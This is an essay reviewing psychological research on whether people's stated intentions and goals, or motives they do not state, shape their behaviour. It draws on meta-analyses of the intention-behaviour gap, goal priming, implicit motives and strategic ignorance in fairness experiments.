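A man might say that he married his wife because she made him laugh. The first condition is met only if her jokes played some part in his decision. The second is not met if he would have said the same about any wife because that is what husbands say. Even if his answer were true, he would not know it, like the man explaining why he enjoyed the party. The stricter requirement is not met if her jokes helped a little but he proposed mainly because he was about to turn forty and was afraid of being alone.

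Hubacher Haerle thinks that sceptics about self-knowledge often assume that every action has one true motive, but an action can have several. Showing that the man was afraid of being alone wouldn't show that he was wrong about the jokes, because both could have moved him. Likewise, evidence that the novelist goes to her circle for admiration doesn't rule out her novel as another motive.

This is a good defence of the claim that people can know *a* motive of theirs, but a weaker one of the stated-goal view, which needs the motives people name to have a substantial effect. Hubacher Haerle is not fully convinced that the stricter requirement is necessary, and suggests that people may only be able to identify fairly minor causes. If so, someone could know one of their motives and still be badly mistaken about what mainly drives them.

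Some psychologists doubt that people have broad motives that they could report. Nick Chater, whom Hubacher Haerle discusses, thinks that interpreting real people's motives is no different from interpreting those of fictional characters. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* argues that motives such as the desire for status do not directly influence complex behaviour. On this account, they are interpretations that people put on many smaller mental processes, or patterns that emerge from those processes. A doctor who says she wanted to help people would then be describing such an interpretation or pattern, and so would a cynic who says the doctor wanted status. This is therefore as much a problem for the view that unstated goals drive behaviour as for the view that stated goals do.

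If people do have such motives, introspection is only one way to find out about them. Hubacher Haerle points out that the participants in the classic experiments had little time and nobody to talk to, whereas in ordinary life people can consult their friends, keep a diary or see a therapist. They can also look at their own choices, much as the observers did. A solicitor who says she went into law to help people could list the jobs and cases she has accepted or turned down over ten years. If she took the better-paid work almost every time she had to choose, she would have good reason to doubt that a wish to help people drives her now. The list would be weaker evidence about why she applied to law school at eighteen.

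## What happens to behaviour when intentions and self-descriptions change

A solicitor can know that she wants to help people and still take the best-paid job every time. The best way to find out whether intentions affect behaviour is to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Many researchers have taken the easier approach of asking people what they intend and later checking what they did.

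### Intentions and later behaviour

In 2002, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) that together covered 422 studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that intentions had an average correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour. Intentions also predict behaviour better than attitudes, confidence or personality do.

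Across these studies of 82,107 people, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.53. Squaring that gives the share of the variance, or differences between people, that the two measures have in common, which *Implementation intentions*, by Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, puts at 28%. Psychologists count this as a large effect.

The correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Suppose a man has run with his brother every Sunday for years. He tells a researcher that he intends to run next Sunday, and he does. But he may say so only because he always runs, and go only because his brother rings the doorbell. Their routine would then explain both his answer and his run.

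Research on financial knowledge shows that a correlation can overstate how much one thing affects another. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) report that people who know more about money handle it better, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation was only 0.09 when researchers measured knowledge first and behaviour later. One likely reason is that people also learn from what they do, as when having a pension teaches them about pensions. The studies in Sheeran's synthesis avoid this problem because they measured intentions before behaviour, but something else, like the brother in the earlier example, could still have influenced both.

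### Changing people's intentions

To rule out such explanations, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experimental tests in which researchers assigned people at random to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, or to a control group. They measured the effects with a statistic called *d*:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

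The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If people exercise for three hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, a d of 0.36 would mean an extra 43 minutes a week.

Webb and Sheeran found that treatments that strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36. The effect was weaker for physical activity. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, reviewed 11 experiments in which intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15, or 18 minutes a week in the same example. They thought this might be too little to matter in practice, and that the correlational studies had probably been misleading.

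Other psychologists have drawn similar conclusions. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, contrast correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 in reviews of correlational studies with 0.08 to 0.18 in reviews of experiments. But these figures measure different things. In an experiment, the correlation is between a person's behaviour and the group they were in, and being in the treated group strengthened intentions only moderately. It is fairer to ask how much behaviour should have changed if the whole of Sheeran's correlation were causal. Assuming a straight-line relationship:

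expected change in behaviour = correlation × change in intention = 0.53 × 0.66 ≈ 0.35

This is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found. For physical activity, Conner and Norman report that intentions explain 18% to 20% of the variance in behaviour, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 and an expected change in behaviour of about 0.19. Rhodes and Dickau found a change of 0.15, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.23. So the experiments give little reason to think that the correlations overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. The changes in behaviour were modest mainly because the treatments had only a modest effect on intentions.

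The close match may be partly luck. A talk that makes people want to swim may also tell them where the pool is, which would make intentions look more powerful than they are. But listeners may also say out of politeness that they intend to swim, so their real intentions would have changed less than their answers did. Still, these results are hard to explain if intentions merely reflect what people were going to do anyway.

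### People who intend to act and don't

Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, combined ten studies of 3,899 people. They compared whether people intended to be as active as public health guidelines recommend with whether they then were:

| | Was active enough | Was not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to be | 2% | 21% |

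Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, give the usual formula for the gap between intention and behaviour:

gap = intenders who did not act ÷ all intenders

The gap here is 36 ÷ 78, or 46%. Prestwich and colleagues report similar figures across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the typical study, 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so.

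In nearly all the mismatches, therefore, people intended to act and didn't. For these behaviours, an intention seems to be close to necessary but far from sufficient. If unstated goals drove most of this behaviour, one might expect more people to go to the gym without having said they would. But health researchers mostly study things that take effort and people seldom do by accident. If they had studied snacking in front of the television, they would probably have found many people who did it without intending to.

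People who fail to do what they intended usually give an innocent explanation. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues describe, 70% of the women who had intended to examine their breasts but hadn't done so said they forgot. In another, 45% of those who had failed to exercise said they were too busy. People also say these things when they didn't really want to act. But forgetting is easy. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had something else to attend to.

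Unstated motives better explain what Sheeran and Webb call the "ostrich problem". Few people regularly check their bank balance or keep track of what they eat, although it would help them reach their goals. Sheeran and Webb think that people avoid checking because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Checking does seem to help. Across the 138 tests combined in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016), treatments that made people monitor their progress much more often also changed their behaviour (d = 0.40). A man who stays off the bathroom scales may be protecting his self-image even though this hurts his diet, and he probably wouldn't say so. However, his relief is immediate, so this is weak evidence that a *long-term* unstated goal drives his behaviour.

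### If-then plans

People can often close part of the gap between intention and action by deciding in advance when they will act. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" an *implementation intention*. In an experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, half the participants planned how they would collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half planned how they would spend it. In the first group, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% in the second. The first group also recognised words such as "corridor" more quickly, which suggests that the plan had prepared them to notice the opportunity to collect it.

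This experiment also helps to show whether people's excuses are genuine. Planning the route to a coupon doesn't make it more valuable, so a plan should have made little difference if the people who left without one had secretly not wanted it. The large difference it made suggests that many of them did want a coupon and just didn't get round to fetching it, although planning the trip may also have made participants think the researcher expected them to go.

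Many other experiments support if-then plans. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, which Sheeran and Webb cite, found that adding such a plan to an intention improved results by d = 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the newest and largest meta-analysis, covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the plan was meant to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, which would be odd if the plans worked merely by setting off a reaction.

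Yet these plans work partly by making people react to a cue. In Prestwich and colleagues' account, the cue comes to control the action, so the person acts quickly and without having to think, much as they would from habit. Suppose the novelist plans that if she has finished supper, she will open her laptop. Anyone watching would see her react to finishing supper, but unless they knew about the plan, they would not see that she had chosen the cue herself, for the sake of the book.

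### When somebody else sets the goal

*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton et al., 2017) combined 384 tests from randomised experiments to measure the effect of goals on their own. In each test, the treated group had a goal and the control group got the same treatment without one. Most control groups were told only to do their best. Setting a goal improved behaviour or performance (d = 0.34), and difficult goals had a larger effect (d = 0.45) than easy ones (d = 0.25), as goal-setting theory predicts.

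The effect was also larger when the researchers measured what the goal was about (0.37) than when they measured something indirectly related (0.18), such as the weight of people whose goal was to resist certain foods. If people had only become keener to please the researcher, they might have tried harder at everything.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the goals that people set for themselves and pursue for years. Somebody else set the goal in 74% of the tests. About two-thirds used university students, and nearly half involved mental tasks such as finishing a maze in a certain number of moves. The average follow-up was about two weeks. If a student does better at a maze because a researcher gave her a target, that is evidence that a goal can affect behaviour once someone has it, but not that her own ambition to become a barrister affects how she spends her evenings.

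### Asking people and telling people

An intention and the words that express it usually occur together, so some of an intention's apparent effect may come from the words. Researchers can test this by asking some people about their intentions and not asking others. In one such study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the proportion who said two months later that they were exercising from 14% to 26%.

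That result is unusually large. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24, which fell to 0.15 after adjustment for studies that probably went unpublished because they found nothing. The effect was smaller for difficult behaviours and faded with time. There was no clear effect on risky or undesirable behaviour.

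Asking people to *predict* their behaviour had an effect of 0.29. Asking only what they intended had an effect of 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if Velleman is right that people act to make their self-descriptions come true, since a prediction is a self-description. But the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, the effect of asking seems too small to explain the link between intentions and behaviour.

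Who puts the goal into words also seems to matter little. Epton and colleagues found no difference between experiments in which the researcher said the goal aloud, the researcher wrote it down, or the participant wrote it down. This counts against the popular idea that writing down your goals is especially effective.

Telling other people about a goal may matter more. In Epton and colleagues' data, goals had considerably larger effects when people set them publicly. Harkin and colleagues found that monitoring progress worked better when people reported their results or made them public. McGeer's account of self-knowledge predicts this, because other people can hold someone to what they have said. However, these findings compare separate experiments, which were not assigned to be public or private. The public experiments may have differed in other ways that matter, since goals also worked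 better in schools and workplaces and when a group shared them. In a smaller set of 21 tests, having people sign a witnessed contract as well as set a goal had no clear effect, although on McGeer's account a signed promise should be especially hard to retract.

However, Sheeran and Webb report that people become less likely to carry out an intention when it serves their wish to be a certain kind of person and others notice the intention. They explain that these people already feel like that kind of person and no longer need to act. For example, someone who plans to write a novel might tell her friends about it, see that they are interested, and go home feeling like a novelist. If so, the announcement has given her part of what she wanted, which suggests that she wanted to be a writer at least as much as she wanted to write.

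### Blocking the inner voice

People also state goals silently to themselves. Scott Alexander compared these statements to progress messages that a program could run without. Psychologists can nearly eliminate them by having people repeat something meaningless aloud, which makes it hard to talk to oneself at the same time.

In *The role of inner speech in task switching*, from 2003, Emerson and Miyake had people work through lists of sums, alternating between adding and subtracting. Repeating "a-b-c" aloud made them much slower at alternating, but it slowed them less when each sum had a plus or minus sign to remind them what to do. The inner voice therefore seems to work as a reminder.

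Some people say they have little or no inner speech. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 such people with 47 who reported a lot of inner speech. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhymed, but they switched between tasks just as well. They may have found other ways to keep track, such as picturing the next step or tapping a finger.

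Alexander's comparison is therefore only partly right. Silencing the inner voice does affect what people do if they are used to talking to themselves. But the goal itself doesn't depend on the voice, because people keep adding and subtracting without it. These tasks take only minutes, though, so they don't show whether someone could pursue a career for ten years without ever putting that goal into words.

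### False self-descriptions

Sheeran and Webb report that people who think of themselves as exercisers carry out their intentions to exercise more often than people who don't. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, also found that identity affects whether intentions turn into activity. But someone may call herself an exerciser because she has always exercised. To find out whether a self-description has effects of its own, researchers need to give people one that doesn't come from their past behaviour.

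In a 2018 paper, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues adapted the choice-blindness method used with the swapped photographs. They asked 140 participants to mark their views on political issues, then covertly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. A participant who had opposed a tax, for example, might see a form on which she appeared to support it. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to explain them.

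Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained the views attributed to them. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same results.

These experiments support the claim that a statement can affect people even if it was false when they appeared to make it. The woman didn't support the tax, but after arguing for it she may have supported it a little, or at least opposed it less. The experiments also suggest that reasons matter more than labels, since merely confirming an answer had less effect than defending it. This fits McGeer's view that people partly make up their minds by saying what they think.

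It is less clear how far the result extends to behaviour. The researchers measured what people said a week later, not how they voted or what they gave money to. Some participants may also have remembered their supposed answers and tried to be consistent. And people can change their opinion about a tax without having to do anything else. Convincing a man that he once said he wanted to run a marathon might get him to say so again a week later, but getting him to train for one would be harder.

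### What intentions leave unexplained

The 28% of variance in behaviour that intentions explain is a measure of differences between people in a particular group, not of how much of each person's behaviour their intentions control. The other 72% therefore doesn't show that something else, such as a hidden goal, steers people most of the time. Suppose fifty people all intend to get to the office by nine, and arrive at slightly different times because of the buses. Their intentions explain none of the variance in their arrival times, because everyone has the same intention, even though none of them would be there without it.

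Some of the remaining variance comes from how researchers measure intentions and behaviour. Jekauc and colleagues complain that studies often ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then compare the answer with how many minutes they exercised last week. A woman who had flu last week would be counted as not following through, even if she exercised regularly for the rest of the six months. But better measurement can also lower the variance explained. Conner and Norman report that intentions, together with people's sense of control, explained 26% of the variance in self-reported physical activity but only 12% when researchers measured activity objectively. One reason may be that people's reports partly reflect the exercise they meant to do.

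People's intentions also change, and those that change predict behaviour less well. In seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions didn't, or 36% and 7% of the variance. Jekauc and colleagues cite research in which about half the variation in intentions to be active was within the same person over time rather than between people. A man who intends on Monday to go to the gym, but no longer intends to by Thursday, isn't acting against his intention when he stays at home that day. A hidden goal could have changed his mind, but an ordinary cause such as a bad night's sleep could have too.

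People's other stated goals may also keep them from acting on an intention. In one set of experiments that Conner and Norman describe, getting people to put exercise ahead of their other goals strengthened the link between their intentions and how active they were. A father who skips the gym to help his daughter with her homework is acting on a goal he would readily state. Sometimes the obstacle is poor access rather than a competing goal. Albarracín and colleagues found that making a behaviour easier to access changed it more than giving people information or changing their beliefs did. People who don't get vaccinated until a clinic opens nearby may have wanted the vaccine all along.

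Finally, a pattern across a group may not hold for anyone in it. In a study of more than 7,000 adults that Jekauc and colleagues cite, people who felt healthier were more active. But when a person's health got worse, they tended to become more active afterwards, perhaps because the decline had frightened them. Similarly, a moderate correlation between intentions and behaviour could come from a mix of people who nearly always do what they intend and people who hardly ever do.

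Unexplained variance isn't evidence for hidden goals or for the reactive view, though hidden goals may still exist. To test whether the novelist's missing chapters reveal a wish for admiration, researchers would need to measure that wish separately. They would then have to show that, among people who intend equally firmly to write a novel, those who most want admiration spend more evenings at the circle and fewer at their desks.

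## Whether unstated motives shape behaviour over time

To find out whether a wish for admiration keeps the novelist from writing, researchers would have to measure that wish without relying on her own account. The best-known method is to score stories she writes about pictures. Researchers have also tried to prompt goals in people without their noticing, and have observed what people do when they can avoid learning whether they are hurting someone.

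### What picture stories predict

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and found that implicit motives, measured from stories people write about pictures, barely match the motives people report. The average correlation was 0.13, even after a correction for measurement error. The match was no better in older samples than in younger ones, which suggests that people don't discover their implicit motives with age. People's specific goals also matched their stories no better than their general self-descriptions did (0.09 compared with 0.14). This counts against the idea that people choose their stated goals to satisfy motives they can't name.

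A useless story test would also correlate weakly with questionnaires, so the case for implicit motives depends on what the stories predict. *Testing the convergent and discriminant validity of three implicit motive measures* (Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2015) lists many successful predictions. Achievement themes in people's stories predicted their income many years later, and intimacy themes predicted how happy their marriages were after 17 years. The implicit affiliation motive predicted how often people had contact with others, but the explicit one didn't. In another study, the implicit achievement motive predicted how well people did on a maths task but not whether they chose to lead a group, a kind of choice that explicit motives predict. Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis of achievement motivation also found that stories and questionnaires predict different kinds of outcome.

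The 17-year result is surprising because the scores themselves aren't very stable. The formula that Schultheiss and Pang fitted to repeated tests implies a correlation of only about 0.22 between scores from stories written 17 years apart. The motive may be stable but the test may measure it poorly, or the motive's effects may outlast it. For example, a man's enjoyment of closeness may affect whom he marries and how he treats her in the first few years, and the marriage may still be happy long after his tastes have changed. A motive score could therefore predict an outcome 17 years later even if the motive didn't influence his behaviour throughout that time.

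Schüler and colleagues also chose these studies to illustrate the successes of implicit motives, so their list doesn't show how often similar predictions failed.

### Three tests of the same motives

Schüler and colleagues gave 202 students three tests that are supposed to measure implicit motives. One was the usual picture story exercise. In the operant motive test, people look at line drawings and write short answers to questions about the main character. In the multi-motive grid, they look at pictures and say whether ready-made statements, such as "Hoping to acquire a good standing", fit them.

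The tests of unstated motives hardly agreed with each other. Of the nine correlations between different tests of the same motive, only two were distinguishable from zero, at 0.14 and 0.15. Three questionnaires about explicit motives agreed much more closely, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.46.

Imprecise measurement can't easily explain so little agreement. Suppose each test would correlate 0.60 with itself if people took it again a week later, as picture stories do. Two such tests of exactly the same motive should then correlate with each other at about:

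√(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.60

To look for the cause, the researchers rescored 50 participants' picture stories using the rules of the operant motive test. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.71 for achievement, but only 0.26 for power. A person's measured power motive therefore depends a good deal on the scoring manual.

The results for affiliation also fit poorly with McClelland's theory. All three tests correlated more closely with the students' stated goals about friendship (0.15 to 0.23) than with one another. These correlations are small, and with so many comparisons, some may be due to chance.

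Defenders of implicit motives can reply that the two newer tests may be worse. Most of the successful long-run predictions used picture stories, and Schüler and colleagues say the evidence for that test is much stronger. If so, the older findings stand, but only as findings about whatever picture stories measure, and a success with one of the other tests adds little support. Anyone testing the novelist's wish for admiration should also choose the test beforehand, because with three available they could probably find one that gave the answer they expected.

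### Starting a goal without awareness

In *goal priming*, a psychologist tries to use a cue to start a goal without the person's knowledge. If this works, researchers can create an unverbalised goal and observe its effects, instead of having to infer the goal from behaviour.

*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) describes the classic experiment, which John Bargh and colleagues published in 2001. Seventy-eight people did a word-search puzzle. Some looked for words such as "compete", "succeed" and "win", and others for words such as "ranch" and "carpet". Those who had found the achievement words did better on further puzzles, and Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well.

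In a second experiment, they reported that the effect was stronger after a five-minute delay, which helps to distinguish a goal from an association. Reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse", but effects of that kind should fade within minutes, whereas someone with an unfulfilled goal should keep trying to reach it.

Harris and colleagues repeated both experiments. In the first, participants took a folded puzzle, taped shut, from a box so that the experimenter couldn't know who had which words. They then had ten minutes to find up to 30 words in three new puzzles. People who had seen the achievement words found 17.8 on average, and the others found 19.4. This difference was in the opposite of the predicted direction, though it could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 66 people waited five minutes between the puzzles, and again the achievement words made no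 difference.

Bargh no longer had most of the original materials, so Harris and colleagues had to make their own puzzles, and some difference between the two sets may have affected the results. But if goal priming depends on the layout of a word search, it is unlikely to explain much of what people do outside a laboratory. Other researchers had cited the original paper more than 1,100 times by then, yet FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this one attempt to repeat it.

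Reviews of the wider research are more favourable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 352 results from experiments with words related to actions or goals, and found an average effect of about d = 0.35. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 results and found an average of d = 0.37. It included cues such as banknotes and national flags, which don't refer to any particular action.

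However, experiments that find an effect are easier to publish, so an average of the available results is likely to be too high. Dai and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this:

| Method | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Correction for larger effects in small studies, milder version | 0.29 |
| The same correction, stricter version | 0.15 |
| Assuming researchers mostly publish significant results, whatever their direction | 0.27 |
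| Assuming researchers mostly publish significant results in the expected direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

The conclusions differ greatly depending on whether we assume that negative results were as likely to be published as positive ones, or less likely. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their data include both kinds of result. But a researcher who found that the word "win" made people perform worse would probably have had more trouble publishing than one who found that it helped, which favours the second. A method that Dai and colleagues consider better suited to their data still gave an effect above zero under either assumption.

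In a preregistered study, researchers commit to a method and analysis before collecting the data. Only 13 results came from such studies, too few to settle whether priming ever works. But the uncertainty range around their average runs from −0.20 to 0.24, so they fit badly with a general effect of 0.37.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack criticises this meta-analysis in *Priming MAY Work*, a January 2026 post on Replication Index. Most of the post is an assessment by ChatGPT, but its main objection is a good one. An average across such varied experiments doesn't show when a cue will work, so it can't predict the result of the next experiment.

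One finding by Dai and colleagues suggests that goals are involved. Words related to an action stopped having their usual effect when researchers made the action less valuable to people, which should not happen if the effect came from association alone. But 89% of the studies did not vary the action's value, and making an action more valuable did not strengthen the effect.

Even a real effect might not support the unstated-goal view. *The Addict in Us all* discusses experiments by Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers in which flashing a goal together with something pleasant, too briefly for people to notice, made them want the goal more and act accordingly. The paper explains this by arguing that cues set off desires whose strength reflects past rewards. On that account, someone who tries harder after reading "win" is rather like a smoker who wants a cigarette after seeing an ashtray, which is what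 the reactive view predicts.

### A photograph at work

Some of the largest reported effects come from workplaces. The management researcher Gary Latham and his collaborator Amanda Shantz showed employees at a fundraising call centre a photograph of a woman winning a race, and those employees raised nearly 30% more money than others. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Latham and his colleagues put the average effect of such cues in field studies at 0.68, twice the effect that Epton and colleagues found for giving people a goal. It would be strange if seeing a photograph of a runner improved employees' performance more than being given a goal.

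Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, objected that the meta-analysis had left out some relevant studies and included one that didn't belong. Their own list had 13 results from 683 people, with an average effect of 0.64. But the smallest studies had the largest effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The two corrections for this bias that they considered acceptable gave effects of −0.71 and 0.30, and the second was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The photograph is very unlikely to make people much worse at their jobs, so the −0.71 mainly shows how little 13 small studies can establish.

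These studies had about 30 people in each group. Shanks and Vadillo calculate that if the true effect were 0.30, a study of that size would detect it only 31% of the time. So even if the photograph had an effect of that size, about two-thirds of such studies should have failed to detect it.

Latham's group replied with *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, which reports an average effect of 0.44 across 43 results from 3,449 people. The three added studies were all laboratory experiments, so they don't strengthen the evidence from workplaces.

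Schimmack returned to the dispute in *Gary Latham* (Replication Index, August 2026). Using data that Latham's group had made public, he found that Latham and his collaborators had obtained significant results 78% of the time, compared with 24% for other laboratories. Latham told him that there were no unpublished failures and that his studies had probably worked because he ran pilot studies first. A pilot study might help a researcher pick a better photograph, but one of these experiments had only 20 participants, and piloting can't make a study that small reliable.

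Schimmack also looked at four later experiments by Guy Itzchakov and Latham in which some people saw the photograph without receiving feedback on their performance. The combined effect was 0.13, and the true effect may well be zero. He accepts that the photograph might work when people do get feedback, but even then the reason may not be an unconscious goal. Itzchakov and Latham themselves proposed that the photograph works through goals people set for themselves. An employee who sees a winner, learns that she raised £200 yesterday and decides to raise £250 today has an ordinary stated goal.

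The evidence that survives suggests that a cue may briefly push people a little further towards something they already value. These experiments usually followed people for a few minutes, or at most until the end of a shift or a course, so they provide no evidence that an unnoticed cue could start a pursuit that lasts for years.

### Choosing not to know

Experiments on fairness provide better evidence of aims that people don't state. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which a person can get $6 while a stranger gets $1, or both can get $5. Most people choose $5 each, and many researchers had concluded from this that people want fair outcomes.

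In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this conclusion by letting people stay uncertain about how their choice would affect the stranger. In one variation, a woman still knows that one option will pay her $6 and the other $5, but not whether the $6 option is good or bad for the stranger. She can click a button to find out for free. Many people did not click, and they behaved less generously as a result.

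The experiment is informative because it leaves the possible payments alone and changes only what people can avoid knowing. Consider what three simple aims would lead someone to do:

| Aim | When the stranger's payment is visible | When it is hidden behind a button |
|---|---|---|
| A fair outcome | Chooses $5 each | Clicks, then chooses fairly |
| As much money as possible | Takes $6 | Takes $6 without clicking |
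| Money, without feeling selfish | Chooses $5 each | Takes $6 without clicking |

A wish to take the money and still think well of oneself explains why people are generous when the consequences are plain but decline to look when they are hidden. A wish to be fair doesn't explain the refusal to look, since a fair person has every reason to click, and a wish only for money doesn't explain the generosity, since it would have led people to take the $6. People could hardly state the aim that explains both, even silently, because anyone who thought "I won't look, so that I can take the money with a clear conscience" would no longer have a clear conscience.

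Another variation creates uncertainty by having two people choose at the same time, with the stranger losing out only if both choose selfishly. According to Marginal Revolution, each person is then much more likely to choose selfishly, presumably because neither has to feel that the result was their fault.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind experiment, in which the researchers could not link people to their choices. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to look good to the researchers, and more likely that they were protecting their opinion of themselves.

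*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When people could avoid information about how their choice affected others, 40% did so on average, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given the information. The 15.6-point difference is a better guide than the 40% to how many people were looking for an excuse, because many of those who avoided the information would presumably have taken the extra money anyway.

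Some of the others may have been lazy or inattentive. Someone who would have been fair if told the facts, but who couldn't be bothered to click, would produce the same result. Laziness can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some experiments people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

If people choose not to look because they want to protect their self-image, making a choice feel more moral could backfire. Vu suggests that moralistic appeals threaten people's self-image and so encourage them not to look, although researchers still need to test this properly. Such a test would help distinguish this motive from laziness, because someone who is merely lazy should be more likely to click after hearing that the choice is important.

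These experiments are good evidence for an unstated aim, but each decision takes only a minute or so. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid the same facts for decades. A man may never ask how the factory that makes his shirts treats its workers. He can stay ignorant without a lifelong plan to do so, just by changing the subject each time it comes up. His friends may make this easier. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it.

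### A taste or a long-term goal

The same question matters more for implicit motives because they are thought to shape whole lives. Schultheiss and colleagues define an implicit motive as a capacity to find certain experiences rewarding and others unpleasant, which is closer to a taste than a goal.

Suppose a teacher loves the moment when a noisy class falls silent. Early in her career, she volunteers to take assembly because she enjoys it. She later applies to be head of year because it sounds more fun than marking. She becomes a deputy head for much the same reason, and at fifty she is running the school. She may never have thought further ahead than the next term, though somebody at her retirement party says that she always wanted to be in charge.

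An unstated motive doesn't have to be strong to shape behaviour over time. Suppose a woman makes twenty separate choices in her career between a job with more influence over people and one with less. If she has no preference, the chance that she picks the job with more influence more than ten times is 41%. If she likes influence just enough to pick it 65% of the time, the chance rises to 88%. Any one of these choices would reveal little about her, but her career as a whole would probably appear to move towards influence. This may be why the stories people tell about pictures can predict how their lives turn out, even if those stories are a poor guide to what someone does on a given afternoon.

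Schultheiss and colleagues describe experiments that show how such a taste could shape behaviour. People learned a complicated sequence of movements without realising they were learning it. Those with a strong power motive learned it better when it led to victory over another person, and worse when it led to defeat. Winning or losing made no such difference to people with a weak power motive. So the motive strengthened whatever behaviour had just brought a rewarding experience. A reactive agent with a lasting taste for influence would learn in the same way.

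To find out whether the teacher also has a long-term goal, researchers would need to separate what she enjoys now from where it leads. They could do this by changing only what she knows about her prospects:

| What she learns | If she only enjoys influence | If she is aiming to run a school |
|---|---|---|
| Two dull years in the timetabling office would lead to a headship | Turns the office job down | Takes it |
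| The office job no longer leads to a headship | Turns it down | Turns it down |
| Her present job, which she loves, rules out a headship | Stays | Starts looking for another job |

The third case is especially useful because her daily work is as enjoyable as before. If she leaves as soon as she hears the news, she is responding to an outcome she hasn't yet experienced. Studies that compare the stories people wrote with their careers or marriages many years later can't show this, because either a taste or a goal could lead to the same career or marriage.

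One complication is that headteachers earn more, so the researchers would have to offer her a similar salary either way. She might also put up with the timetabling office because she enjoys daydreaming about the headship, which would give the dull job an immediate reward. But the daydream is about a distant outcome, and if it keeps her in the office for two years, it has the same effect as a long-term goal.

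The greater problem for the unstated-goal view is that people who plan this far ahead can usually state their goal. Schultheiss and colleagues, like McClelland, attribute deliberate decisions to explicit motives. By their account, a teacher who accepts two dull years to get a headship is probably acting on a stated goal, even if her desire for influence made the post attractive.

To show that an unstated long-term goal was shaping someone's behaviour, researchers would need a case where her actions don't fit the reason she gives for them. Suppose a teacher says, sincerely, that she wants a timetabling job because it would shorten her journey to work. Then she learns that the job no longer leads to a headship. The journey would still be just as short, but she withdraws her application and applies for a dull job across town that does lead to a headship.

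## Whether habits still serve a goal

If a teacher withdraws her application for a dull job as soon as she hears that it no longer leads to a headship, the headship was probably her goal. Researchers who study habits use the same reasoning in a test called *outcome devaluation*. They teach a person or an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action continues.

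### Making a reward worthless

Researchers developed the test with rats, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let it eat pellets in its home cage until it is full, or make it feel sick after eating them, and put it back with the lever. Pressing now delivers nothing, so the rat can't discover by eating another pellet that it no longer wants them. If it presses less than it would for food it still wants, it must know that pressing brings pellets and take into account that it doesn't want any.

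After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers. After long training they keep pressing, and most researchers conclude that the sight of the lever now sets off the response by itself.

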